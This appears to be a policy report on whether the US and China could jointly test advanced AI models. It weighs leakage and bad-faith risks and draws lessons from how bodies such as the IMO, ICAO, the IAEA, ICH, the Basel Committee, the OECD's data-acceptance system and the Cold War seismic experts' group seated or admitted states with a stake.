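The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but their written commitments are modest. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording, with "super intelligence" in place of AI. Neither passage commits the governments to testing models, sharing results or giving anyone access to a laboratory.

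Trump wrote before the visit that he wanted to leave the subject of AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, CBS News quoted Trump as saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

The most direct reference to testing came on 10 November. Bessent said in prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest they have come to joint work on testing. But this was one official's expectation, and sharing best practices involves much less than giving access to models before deployment.

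Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. It also cites a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both sides wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". No joint text seems to have turned these remarks into commitments, and the reported remarks do not mention the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected.

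The US and China were still competing when their leaders met. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The incident channel is the most practical of the September promises. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said the channel can't work until each government has a system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments agree on what counts as serious.

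This requires some of the same work as testing, because technical staff would have to judge what a system did and whether it could do it again. Triolo suggested that these staff might come from existing safety institutes. But a notice can only limit the damage from a bad model after something has gone wrong, while a test before release might have prevented it.

### Leaks, lost leads and bad faith

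The most obvious objection to testing with a rival is that it would spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. A serious test of a model's hacking ability may draw on details of a country's own networks, and a joint test can also expose the model and the testers' systems to tampering. The usual reply is to leave such subjects out of joint tests. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early trials of secure environments that keep test data private. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), on ways to verify AI agreements, suggests that AI systems might one day run evaluations without leaking sensitive data.

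Leaving out dangerous subjects prevents leaks but gives up much of the benefit of joint testing. China's inclusion was meant to allow testers to examine the worst dangers of its unreleased models, which are the subjects being left out. Better methods and comparable results would still be worth having. The technical safeguards would solve more of the problem if they worked reliably, but nobody has yet shown that they do between rival governments.

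Another worry is that cooperation would help the rival catch up, especially if the two sides shared elicitation techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test can also give a developer a target. This objection matters more to the country in the lead, and Trump made the same point about "opening up" more bluntly.

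Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, acknowledges the danger and wants Britain to screen each exchange for it, which he thinks Britain has the expertise to do. He would begin with emergency plans, shared requirements for models that reach certain levels of risk, and independent research on verification, all recommended by a group of Chinese and Western scientists. These would give China little help in building better models. CAISI's published evaluations may already give Chinese developers some help, since they show where DeepSeek's model is weakest, so Washington is evidently willing to give a little help when it sees a benefit.

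A rival might also take part in bad faith. It could submit a weaker version of its model, plant a hidden flaw in verification software to let it cheat later, or use meetings on standards to help its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. On standards, they acknowledge that Chinese companies and officials have sometimes pushed rules that suit China, but they regard this as the exception and note that the main standards bodies still function.

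Open development deals fairly well with hidden flaws in software, but less well with a state that withholds its best model from joint testing. To detect that, inspectors would need to know what a country's large computing centres are running, which is far more intrusive than anything the American and Chinese governments have discussed in public. Chinese officials could also doubt that the United States, whose president has said he won't open up American AI, is submitting its best model.

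### Two governments or many?

Even if rivals should test together, they could do it without a multilateral body. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the field and would avoid the leaks and weaker rules that a larger group might bring.

Bilateral talks have been uneven, however. The U.S. and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the meeting just before the September 2026 summit their "first". This must mean the first of a new series, and more than two years seem to have passed between the two meetings. Talks that depend on relations between two leaders may stop in the kind of crisis they were designed for.

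The two sides also haven't always wanted the same thing from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China seemed to use the earlier dialogue partly to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans treated it as a national security matter and sent specialists in AI safety and technology. Trade negotiators were coordinating the renewed talks, according to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University analysis. The analysis describes this as an advantage because the negotiators already meet often. But they are also used to exchanging concessions, and either side could withhold a safety test during a tariff dispute.

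China would also have to decide who should work with CAISI. Many ministries and agencies have an interest in AI, as does the AI safety association that represents China abroad, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks. Joining a multilateral body wouldn't solve this problem, but it might give Beijing a reason to solve it if members had to name one responsible office.

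A wider body could also have inspectors from third countries, whom both rivals might accept more readily than each other's, and a permanent staff that could keep working between summits. OpenAI's plan would bring in institutes that already have experience of joint tests. But the existing members would have to agree to admit China, and some of them might then say less in meetings. Asia Society expects technical channels between expert bodies, with political oversight above them, to emerge over at least one to two years instead of a single treaty.

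The clearest weakness of a purely bilateral arrangement is that it leaves out other countries that get hurt. When an agent built on an American model breached the health portal, Australia was the victim. Under the September agreement, the United States and China would tell each other about a serious incident, but neither government's text includes a commitment to tell anyone else.

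## How have technical agencies given seats to the states with most at stake?

Other technical fields also have countries in Australia's position, exposed to harm from things they neither build nor control. Most states own few merchant ships, for example, but any state with a coast can suffer an oil spill. Governments wrote rules about what states have at stake into the founding treaties for shipping, aviation, atomic energy and Antarctic research. Under these treaties, a state's stake mostly affects whether it gets a governing role, while membership is open to nearly every state.

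### Who can join, and who decides

The shipping rules are the most detailed. The founding treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) opens membership to all states (Centre for International Law, *1948 Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, 1948). United Nations members only have to sign up to the treaty, while other states generally need approval from two thirds of existing members. Every member sits in the Assembly, which normally meets every two years and elects a smaller Council.

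The Council of the International Maritime Organization now has 40 seats. Ten are reserved for the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services and ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The other twenty go to states with "special interests" in maritime transport or navigation, chosen so that every major region is represented. The treaty also requires the Council to invite any member without a seat to take part, without a vote, in discussions of matters of particular concern to it.

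A seat on the IMO Council gives a state limited control over safety. The Council supervises the organisation's work, but according to IMO's *Council Members*, it can't make recommendations to governments on maritime safety or pollution. The Assembly makes those recommendations, and every member state sits on the Maritime Safety Committee, which drafts the safety rules.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a similar structure. All 193 members vote in its assembly, and ICAO's *Elections of the Council* lists three groups that must be adequately represented on its council: states of "chief importance" in air transport, other states that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and states whose inclusion ensures that every major region is represented. The rule gives no measure of importance. CAPA's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025) lists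 Italy and Australia in the first group and India, one of the world's largest air travel markets, in the second.

A Board of 35 members takes most of the important decisions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's Statute reserves seats for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of materials such as uranium, and for the most advanced member in each region not represented among the ten. The outgoing Board decides which members qualify for these seats, and the General Conference of member states elects the rest of the Board.

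Any UN member can join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but only "consultative parties" take part in decisions. The twelve original signatories have this status permanently. A state that joined later has it only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. About half of the treaty's parties have consultative status.

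| Regime | Deciding body | Stake that counts | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Council of 40 | Providing shipping, seaborne trade, special maritime interests | All members, by vote |
| Aviation | Council of 40 | Importance in air transport, facilities for navigation | All members, by vote |
| Atomic energy | Board of 35 | Advanced nuclear technology (about a third of the seats) | The outgoing Board |
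| Antarctica | Meeting of consultative parties | Substantial research | Existing consultative parties, by consensus |

The last column matters a great deal because even if a treaty reserves seats for the most important states, someone has to decide which states those are. The people deciding may have other reasons to prefer one country to another.

### The dispute over the first Maritime Safety Committee

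The Maritime Safety Committee now includes every IMO member, but it had only fourteen seats when IMO, then called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, held its first Assembly in January 1959. Article 28(a) of the treaty required every committee member to have "an important interest in maritime safety" and at least eight to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The others were to represent the major regions and countries with other important interests in safety, such as those that supplied many crews or carried many passengers.

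The organisation's secretary-general gave the Assembly a list of members' fleets, taken from Lloyd's Register of Shipping, a standard record of merchant ships. It ranked countries by gross registered tonnage, a measure of the size of the ships on each country's register. According to the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the opinion that later settled the matter, nobody challenged the figures. The Assembly nevertheless passed over two of the top eight:

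| Rank by registered tonnage | Country | Result in January 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | Elected |
| 2 | United Kingdom | Elected |
| 3 | Liberia | Rejected, 11 votes to 14, 3 abstentions |
| 4 | Norway | Elected |
| 5 | Japan | Elected |
| 6 | Italy | Elected |
| 7 | Netherlands | Elected |
| 8 | Panama | Rejected, 9 votes to 14, 5 abstentions |
| 9 and 10 | France and West Germany | Elected |

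Liberia and Panama were "flags of convenience", countries where foreign shipowners registered vessels, often to pay less tax or follow lighter rules. Britain proposed that the Assembly vote on each country separately, in the order of the list, until eight had won a majority. Liberia suspected that this procedure was meant to pass it over. The United States suggested postponing the election and letting any member with qualified experts join a temporary committee, but this lost by 14 votes to 12, according to the International Court of Justice's file on the case. The British procedure then passed by 18 votes to 9.

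Britain argued that a country had to pass two tests. It needed an important interest in maritime safety, which the British delegate judged by what it could contribute, and he thought Liberia and Panama could contribute very little. It also had to be a large ship-owning nation, and ships had "really to belong" to the country. The Netherlands agreed that a country's register might say little about its real importance as an owner. Norway later suggested a formula to the court:

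counted tonnage = tonnage under the national flag − the part that foreigners own + tonnage that nationals own under other flags

France relied on a different part of the treaty, which gave committee members four-year terms and allowed them to stand for re-election. Members could therefore presumably lose, and if one of the eight largest nations lost, the committee would no longer contain all eight. France concluded that the Assembly only had to choose eight countries from among the largest. It also cited aviation, where most delegates had treated the rule on council seats as guidance for voters rather than a right that a qualified state could claim.

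Liberia replied that "shall be the largest" left the Assembly no choice. It said the election was needed to fix a date for comparing fleets, because their sizes change. It wanted registered tonnage to be the only test, because the figures were objective and the Assembly had no evidence for applying another. In the International Court of Justice's *Written Statements*, Liberia added that it would have qualified even if only ships registered in the names of its own nationals counted. By the end of 1958 these made up 6.1 million of its 11.1 million tons, enough for fifth place. However, the 6.1 million tons included ships registered to Liberian companies, which could have foreign shareholders.

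Liberia also accused the older maritime nations of bringing a commercial quarrel into a technical committee to eliminate competition from newer shipping states. The United States supported Liberia's reading of the treaty, and its delegate said two countries with 15% of the world's active fleet should not be shut out under any circumstances.

### What the court decided

The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had elected the committee lawfully. On 8 June 1960 the court advised, by nine votes to five, that it had not.

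The court first considered whether the Assembly had any discretion over the eight seats. Britain and its supporters relied on the word "elected", which normally implies a choice. The court answered that the word had to be read in context, as part of a firm instruction to include the largest ship-owning nations. It reasoned that being one of the eight largest in itself gave a country the required interest in safety. If the Assembly could refuse any country it thought lacked that interest, most of Article 28(a) would be pointless.

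The drafting history supported this. A draft of July 1946 gave at least nine of twelve seats to the largest ship-owning nations. India objected that countries without large fleets also had important interests in safety, and the negotiators compromised on eight of fourteen. They disagreed about how many seats the largest ship-owning nations should have, but always assumed that those nations would get them. The word "elected" replaced "selected" only in the last few days, apparently without discussion.

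The court then decided to measure "ship-owning" by registered tonnage, largely because the organisation already used that measure elsewhere. The treaty had come into force when 21 states joined, including seven with at least a million tons each, and nobody had asked who really owned those ships. The Assembly had used registered tonnage to choose Japan and Italy for the Council. It had also based part of each member's fees on tonnage, so Liberia was paying fees on the ships its opponents wanted to exclude.

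Tracing shareholders would have been much harder. The court quoted Britain's own delegate, who had told the Assembly that looking at shareholders' names and nationalities would add "an unnecessarily complicated criterion". Once it had settled on registration, the court saw no need to consider whether a ship must have a "genuine link" with its flag.

*Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (Bishop, 1960) reports the reasons given by two of the dissenting judges. President Klaestad thought that an interest in safety was a separate condition and that no legal formula could measure it. Judge Moreno Quintana considered ownership more important than registration and would have required a genuine link.

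Klaestad had a point, since a country can register many ships and still care little about lifeboats. But the majority also gave a practical reason that is hard to dismiss. The committee could only recommend rules, so it needed the states with legal authority over the ships to cooperate. If a Greek owner registers a tanker in Liberia, Liberia has the authority to make it carry lifeboats.

The opinion was advisory, but the Assembly followed it. In April 1961 it dissolved the committee and set up a new one, while confirming all of the old committee's actions, according to IMO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961). Liberia replaced the United Arab Republic, and the other members, including France and West Germany, kept their seats. Panama still had no seat, presumably because its fleet no longer ranked among the eight largest.

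The members soon changed the rule. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization, Paris, 1965* (1965) enlarged the committee to sixteen and said that eight members would come "from among the ten largest shipowning States". Voters could again choose which of the largest shipowning states to elect. The 1959 result would have been lawful under this wording, because the eight countries elected then were the top ten without Liberia and Panama. A later amendment opened the committee to all the organization's members, which ended the argument over its seats.

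### Russia's lost elections

Since 2022, Russia has repeatedly failed to win elections to the aviation and shipping councils. It lost its aviation council seat in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It tried to return in September 2025 but got 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to Matt Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. The assembly rejected Russia's request for another vote, and Russia's transport ministry complained of "narrow political interests".

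The aviation council then grew from 36 seats to 40, which gave Russia another chance in November 2026. Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports. Russia didn't stand. UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign minister, who credited pressure from Ukraine and its partners. He isn't a neutral source, and Russia's two earlier defeats would have been reason enough not to stand.

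In shipping, Russia lost its IMO Council seat in December 2023 after holding it for about six decades. TradeWinds reports that it came last of eleven candidates for the ten seats reserved for providers of shipping services. It came last again in November 2025. Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat* lists between 141 and 154 votes for the winners and 87 for Russia. Russia reportedly also received 87 votes in the aviation election two months earlier, so one of the reports may have used the figure from the wrong election.

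Politics clearly played a large part. The British government said it had campaigned to keep Russia off the shipping Council in 2025, according to MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025). It is less clear that politics displaced a country with a stronger stake. The seat Russia lost in 2023 went to Liberia, which by then registered more tonnage than any other country, as The Maritime Executive's *Russia Voted Off of IMO Council* notes. By that measure, replacing Russia probably brought the Council closer to its own rule. Voters had been ignoring tonnage well before the war, when Liberia and the Marshall Islands both lacked Council seats at the same time despite having the second- and third-largest registers.

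A country can also lose its seat when nobody is trying to isolate it. Denmark, a member of the shipping Council since 2001, failed to win re-election in 2025, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Denmark was not re-elected to the Council*.

Russia's opponents also gave safety reasons. The aviation council had raised concerns about interference with satellite navigation signals, which Russia denies causing. A submission published by the Council of the EU argued that Russia was undermining safety at sea. If these charges are true, they complicate the idea of stake. A state that endangers aircraft greatly affects aviation safety, and other governments need its cooperation more than that of most states, but they understandably object to putting it in charge.

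Politics overrode the rule more clearly at the atomic agency. In 1977 its Board gave the seat for Africa's most advanced member to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more developed nuclear industry but was under apartheid. The Statute's wording hadn't changed, but the Board had no fixed measure to apply and did not want to seat South Africa.

Russia's defeats had limited consequences because it remained a member of both organisations. It can still vote in both assemblies and take part in the Maritime Safety Committee. It lost its share in running the organisations because of political conflict, but the other members can still discuss collisions and oil spills with it.

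### How one objection can block an Antarctic application

Canada joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1988 and Belarus in 2006. Both later applied for consultative status. The consultative parties failed to agree on either application at their meetings in 2024 and 2025. Russia and China did not support Canada, and Ukraine and several of its allies did not support Belarus.

The treaty doesn't say how much research is "substantial", so an opponent can always call an applicant's work too thin. The choice of measure also affects who looks better. Belarus has a small Antarctic station, while Canadian scientists have largely worked from other countries' stations. A test based on buildings would favour Belarus, and one based on published research would probably favour Canada. (Counting stations also encourages governments to build them whether or not the science requires it.)

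The vague research requirement does more harm because the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties admit others by consensus. Any one of them can keep Canada out, whereas Russia's opponents had to persuade many governments to keep it off the aviation council. The requirement is also strictest for newcomers, because the original signatories never have to show that they still do research.

The Network for AI testing also works by consensus. If it adopted a stake rule without an agreed measure of stake, its members would be in the same position. Nine could accept that China qualified while the United States alone disagreed.

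### What could take the place of tonnage?

Tonnage had several advantages over any measure of a state's stake in AI. Lloyd's Register existed before the dispute, and both sides accepted its figures. Each ship was on a national register, and an ocean-going fleet was hard to hide. Of the four AI measures, hosting developers comes closest to tonnage, but the AI Index seems to credit the models of Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain, to the United States.

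AI models raise the same problem as the Liberian dispute over what it meant to own a ship. Suppose a team in London builds a model for an American company, using computers in Norway. Britain could claim the model because the researchers work there, the United States because the owner is American, and Norway because the computers are there. Better statistics wouldn't settle which claim should count, just as accurate tonnage figures didn't settle the Liberian dispute.

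The court's practical argument was based on which state had legal authority over a ship. A testing body could similarly ask which government can order a developer to submit a model for testing or delay its release. That test would favour the United States and China, regardless of their politics. It would probably give the EU a claim too, since the EU can set conditions for companies that sell there. The test works poorly for open-weight models once they are public. It also doesn't account for exposure, so Kenya would need other grounds for a seat.

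The exact wording would matter as much as the measure. By number of notable models in 2025, the United States and China were well ahead of South Korea in third place. A treaty that gave seats to "the two largest developers" would have to admit China. If it gave them to "two members elected from among the three largest", voters could choose South Korea over China. Governments could therefore use the second wording to look open to China without admitting it, much as the 1965 amendment would have let the Assembly leave out Liberia.

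Shipping also offers a partial way to discourage states from exaggerating their stake. Because fees rose with tonnage, a country that claimed a bigger fleet had to pay more. An AI testing body could charge members by how many models they host or how many of their people use AI, which would make inflated claims less attractive. Charging by exposure would be a poor idea, since the most exposed countries are often among those least able to pay.

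The shipping Council's mix of seats is probably easier to copy than any single measure. An AI testing body could give some seats to states with authority over developers, some to states that rely heavily on AI, and some to regions that would otherwise have no voice. Other members could speak but not vote when a test particularly concerned them. A Kenyan official could argue for tests in Swahili without first proving that Kenya ranks above Nigeria or Bangladesh.

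Wide membership is easier in shipping than it would be in AI testing because the Maritime Safety Committee's work is far less dangerous to share. A delegate who sees how testers defeated a model's safeguards may learn something that can be used in an attack, which isn't a risk when a Russian delegate helps to write rules on lifeboats. The atomic agency is a closer comparison, since its inspectors handle sensitive information about nuclear sites, but even there a seat on the Board doesn't give a state the technology being inspected.

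AI also changes faster than treaties do. An amendment to add four seats to the aviation council took nearly ten years to come into effect. Governments signed it in October 2016, and it took effect in June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). If a testing body's treaty listed the leading AI states, the list would probably be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The treaty would do better to specify how to measure which states lead, so that the body could recalculate the list before each election.

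## What happened when closed technical bodies admitted outsiders and rivals?

The agencies for shipping, aviation and atomic energy are open to nearly every state. The Network began with ten invited members, which makes it more like the groups that write international standards for medicines and banks. Rich countries founded those two groups and ran them largely alone for decades, but both now include China.

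The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, made chemical safety test results from some non-members count in every member country without admitting those non-members to the organisation.

### Medicines and banks

In 1990, drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). They wanted to agree on the evidence a company must supply before selling a medicine, so that companies would not have to repeat tests for each regulator. Canada and Switzerland became full members in 2014, according to RAPS's *ICH Looks to Global Expansion*.

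A much bigger change followed in October 2015, when ICH became an association under Swiss law, with an assembly as its governing body, and invited regulators from the rest of the world to join. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015) reproduces the announcement, which gives the aim as making ICH "truly global". There was probably a more practical reason too. Drug companies were running trials and buying ingredients in many countries outside the founding group, so guidelines that bound only the founders covered less and less of the work.

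Regulators usually join ICH as observers. An ICH representative told RAPS that the criteria for this are "quite basic". Observers can't vote or appoint experts to working groups. To become a full member, a regulator must take part in meetings and implement some basic guidelines. Members are then expected to implement the others, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. None of these conditions concerns a country's alliances or political system.

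The founders kept a good deal of control. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) lists permanent seats on the management committee for the three founding regulators, the three founding industry associations, Canada and Switzerland. The assembly can elect up to six more members, of whom at most four can be regulators. Elected members can therefore hold at most six of the fourteen seats, however many countries join.

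China's drug regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2017. At a meeting in Kobe a year later, the ICH assembly elected it to the management committee and admitted Taiwan's regulator as a full member, as RAPS's *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members* reports. Few international bodies include both China and Taiwan. By November 2025, ICH had 25 members and 41 observers, and the newest members were Nigeria and South Africa, according to RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025).

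In July 2018 China issued final rules for accepting clinical trial data from abroad, with priority for treatments of critical, rare and childhood diseases, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cancer, Orphan, Pediatric Drug Developers Join China Foreign Data Acceptance Party*. AI testers might hope that a large country from outside their original group would likewise agree to rely on foreign tests. But China had begun to overhaul its drug approvals before it joined ICH, so the overhaul may explain both the membership and the new rules.

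Admitting more members also made ICH membership a less informative sign of a regulator's quality. The World Health Organization (WHO) had used membership to identify "stringent" regulators, whose judgement others could rely on. After the reform, the WHO proposed a new definition of "stringent", as Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports. The AI Network could have the same problem if governments came to treat membership as proof that an institute was good at testing.

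The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision opened up faster, and under more pressure. Central bankers from the main Western economies and Japan founded it in 1974, and it recommends, among other things, how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. At the start of 2009 it had thirteen members, all rich. In March of that year it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia (Basel Committee, 2009). In June it invited the rest of the G20 (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore, which more than doubled the membership in three months (Basel Committee, 2009).

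The financial crisis prompted the Basel Committee to expand. G20 leaders had called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership, and the Committee cited that call. In the same week in March, the Financial Stability Forum, which coordinated financial regulators, also decided to invite the G20 countries that weren't yet members, according to Investment Executive. Two separate bodies are unlikely to have independently decided to expand in the same week, so the push must have come largely from outside.

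Most of the newcomers in effect qualified by belonging to the G20. That is closer to choosing members by their stake than by their political alignment, since the G20 includes large economies with very different politics. Hong Kong and Singapore qualified without belonging to the G20, presumably because they are major financial centres.

The enlarged committee agreed in 2010 on Basel III, which required banks to hold more and better capital. This is some evidence that new members don't always lower standards to what the least willing will accept, but it isn't very strong, because a banking crisis had just made nearly everyone more willing to tighten the rules. The committee's standards also have no legal force until governments adopt them, so a reluctant member could agree to them in Basel and delay adopting them at home.

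### How a chemical test in India comes to count in Germany

ICH and the Basel Committee agree on standards, but that doesn't oblige a government to accept a test somebody else has done. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system does oblige governments to accept others' safety tests on pesticides, medicines, cosmetics, food additives and industrial chemicals, though not tests on human subjects.

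In the 1970s some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent safety studies (OECD, 2015). OECD members responded by writing the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) then required members to accept data from each other's laboratories. They opened this system to non-members in 1997.

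Suppose a company has an Indian laboratory test whether a new pesticide harms fish, and wants to use the result in Germany. This is what has to happen:

1. **The laboratory follows a shared method.** It picks one of more than 160 OECD test guidelines, so German officials know how it ran the test.
2. **It keeps records that an outsider can check.** A named study director signs the plan. Staff enter their observations promptly and sign or initial them, and anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. Quality assurance staff who did not work on the study check it. The laboratory then archives its records, so an inspector can trace the result long afterwards.
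3. **Indian inspectors check the laboratory.** They visit periodically and audit some of its completed studies.
4. **Foreign inspectors check the Indian inspectors.** Two or three experts from other countries watch them carry out an inspection from start to finish. An OECD working group reviews the experts' report. This normally happens every ten years.
5. **Germany accepts the study.** It must use the data in its assessment and can't ask for the same study again.

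German officials can still interpret the fish data differently from their Indian colleagues, ask for additional tests or refuse to allow the pesticide on the market. Governments were probably willing to sign up largely because they gave up the right to demand a repeat of the same tests but kept the decision that matters most to their voters.

The fourth step removes much of the need for political trust. Germany needs to believe that a few foreign specialists can recognise a competent inspection, but it doesn't need to send anyone to the Indian laboratory or judge whether India is a reliable ally.

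Non-members join in stages. A "provisional" participant must accept data from countries whose inspectors have passed evaluation, but those countries don't have to accept its data. It can attend working group meetings and training courses, and send observers to evaluations elsewhere. Once its own inspectors have passed, the OECD Council can invite it to become a full participant with the same rights and duties as OECD members, according to the OECD. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants. Recognition covers only the products that a country's inspectors are qualified to deal with. Argentina's covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries don't have to accept its studies of medicines.

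The results don't follow OECD membership, as the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data* shows. These are four examples:

| Country | OECD member? | Inspectors have passed? | Must participants accept its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iceland | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | Not listed | No |

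Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg, like Iceland, had to accept Indian data, but India did not have to accept theirs. This obligation depended on a test of competence in which membership of the club mattered unusually little.

Politics could still affect the final decision, because the Council that issues the invitation consists of OECD members. They have never had to decide whether to invite a serious rival whose inspectors had passed. China's absence doesn't show that they would refuse one, since China may not have asked to take part.

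Some Chinese laboratories have tried to get around the problem by seeking certification abroad. Medicilon (2025), a Shanghai company that carries out drug research for others, announced that Hungary had certified it as following the OECD principles, after an earlier certification from Mexico. Hungary's certificate may persuade a regulator to accept Medicilon's data, but other governments have no duty to accept data from a laboratory in a non-participating country, even if a participant has inspected it. They can accept the data voluntarily if they find it sound.

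The OECD now puts the savings at about €410 million a year, up from an estimate of €309 million in 2019. Much of this comes from companies not having to repeat tests, which gives them a reason to support the system. The savings show that governments accept each other's data, but not how often they accept a bad study.

### Seismologists from both Cold War blocs

Countries that joined ICH or the chemical testing system accepted rules that others had mostly written. The Group of Scientific Experts is a better precedent for rivals who have no shared rules yet, because specialists from both Cold War blocs designed its system together.

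In 1976, following a proposal from neutral Sweden, the disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a group of government-appointed experts to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record it. A treaty banning tests would need enough stations to pick up the signals and a shared way of analysing them. Experts from 30 states took part in the work that led to the group's 1984 report, along with representatives of the World Meteorological Organization, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

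The group ran three international trials, each more ambitious than the one before:

| Trial | What countries exchanged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly measurements read from seismograms | Daily reports, open to every participant |
| 1991 | Measurements and the recorded waveforms | 34 countries, for seven weeks |
| From 1995 | Data for a prototype of the treaty's monitoring system | Full-scale operation from 1 January 1995 |

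In *The GSE Story*, Console describes how the 1984 trial worked. Analysts at each station examined the day's seismograms by eye and noted when each wave arrived and how large it was. National centres put these readings into a standard format and sent them by telex over the weather agencies' communication lines, and every participant could see all the data.

Sharing only readings was cheap and revealed little, but it required a lot of trust. If a government left out an awkward event, the others couldn't check the original recording. Sharing the recordings themselves, called waveforms, makes omissions harder to hide because foreign analysts can examine the signal. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms in 1986, and the group agreed to a large trial a year later.

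That trial's main phase ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, according to a later report to the Conference on Disarmament. Stations sent data to experimental international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, which processed it and sent the results back to the participants. Because Moscow and Washington each had a centre, neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. The main purpose was to test whether the procedures worked, rather than to detect nuclear tests.

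Seismic monitoring was the most advanced of the four technologies planned for the test-ban treaty, and Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit. The Conference on Disarmament reported that by the group's 1996 session, experts from twelve non-member states were also taking part, including Israel, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. Governments finished the treaty that year and included a seismic network modelled on the group's work. The network operates even though the treaty has not come into force.

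The group took twenty years to reach that point, and both superpowers kept testing weapons in the meantime despite its progress on methods. The exchange of waveforms came only as relations were improving, and the Soviet Union dissolved six months after the 1991 trial. The scientists had a design ready when the politicians wanted one, but it is much harder to argue that the scientists' cooperation made the politicians want it.

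The signal from an explosion also crosses borders, so nobody had to show a rival the inside of a weapon, and earthquakes supplied harmless events to practise on every day. American and Chinese testers could similarly practise together on published AI models, but a model running privately in a data centre sends out no such signal.

### What CERN ended, and what it kept

Throughout the Cold War, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exchanged staff and equipment with a research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, according to the CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). But CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

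In March 2022, CERN's council, which represents its member states, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, according to the CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*. In December 2023, the council decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024, and the one with Russia ended on 30 November that year.

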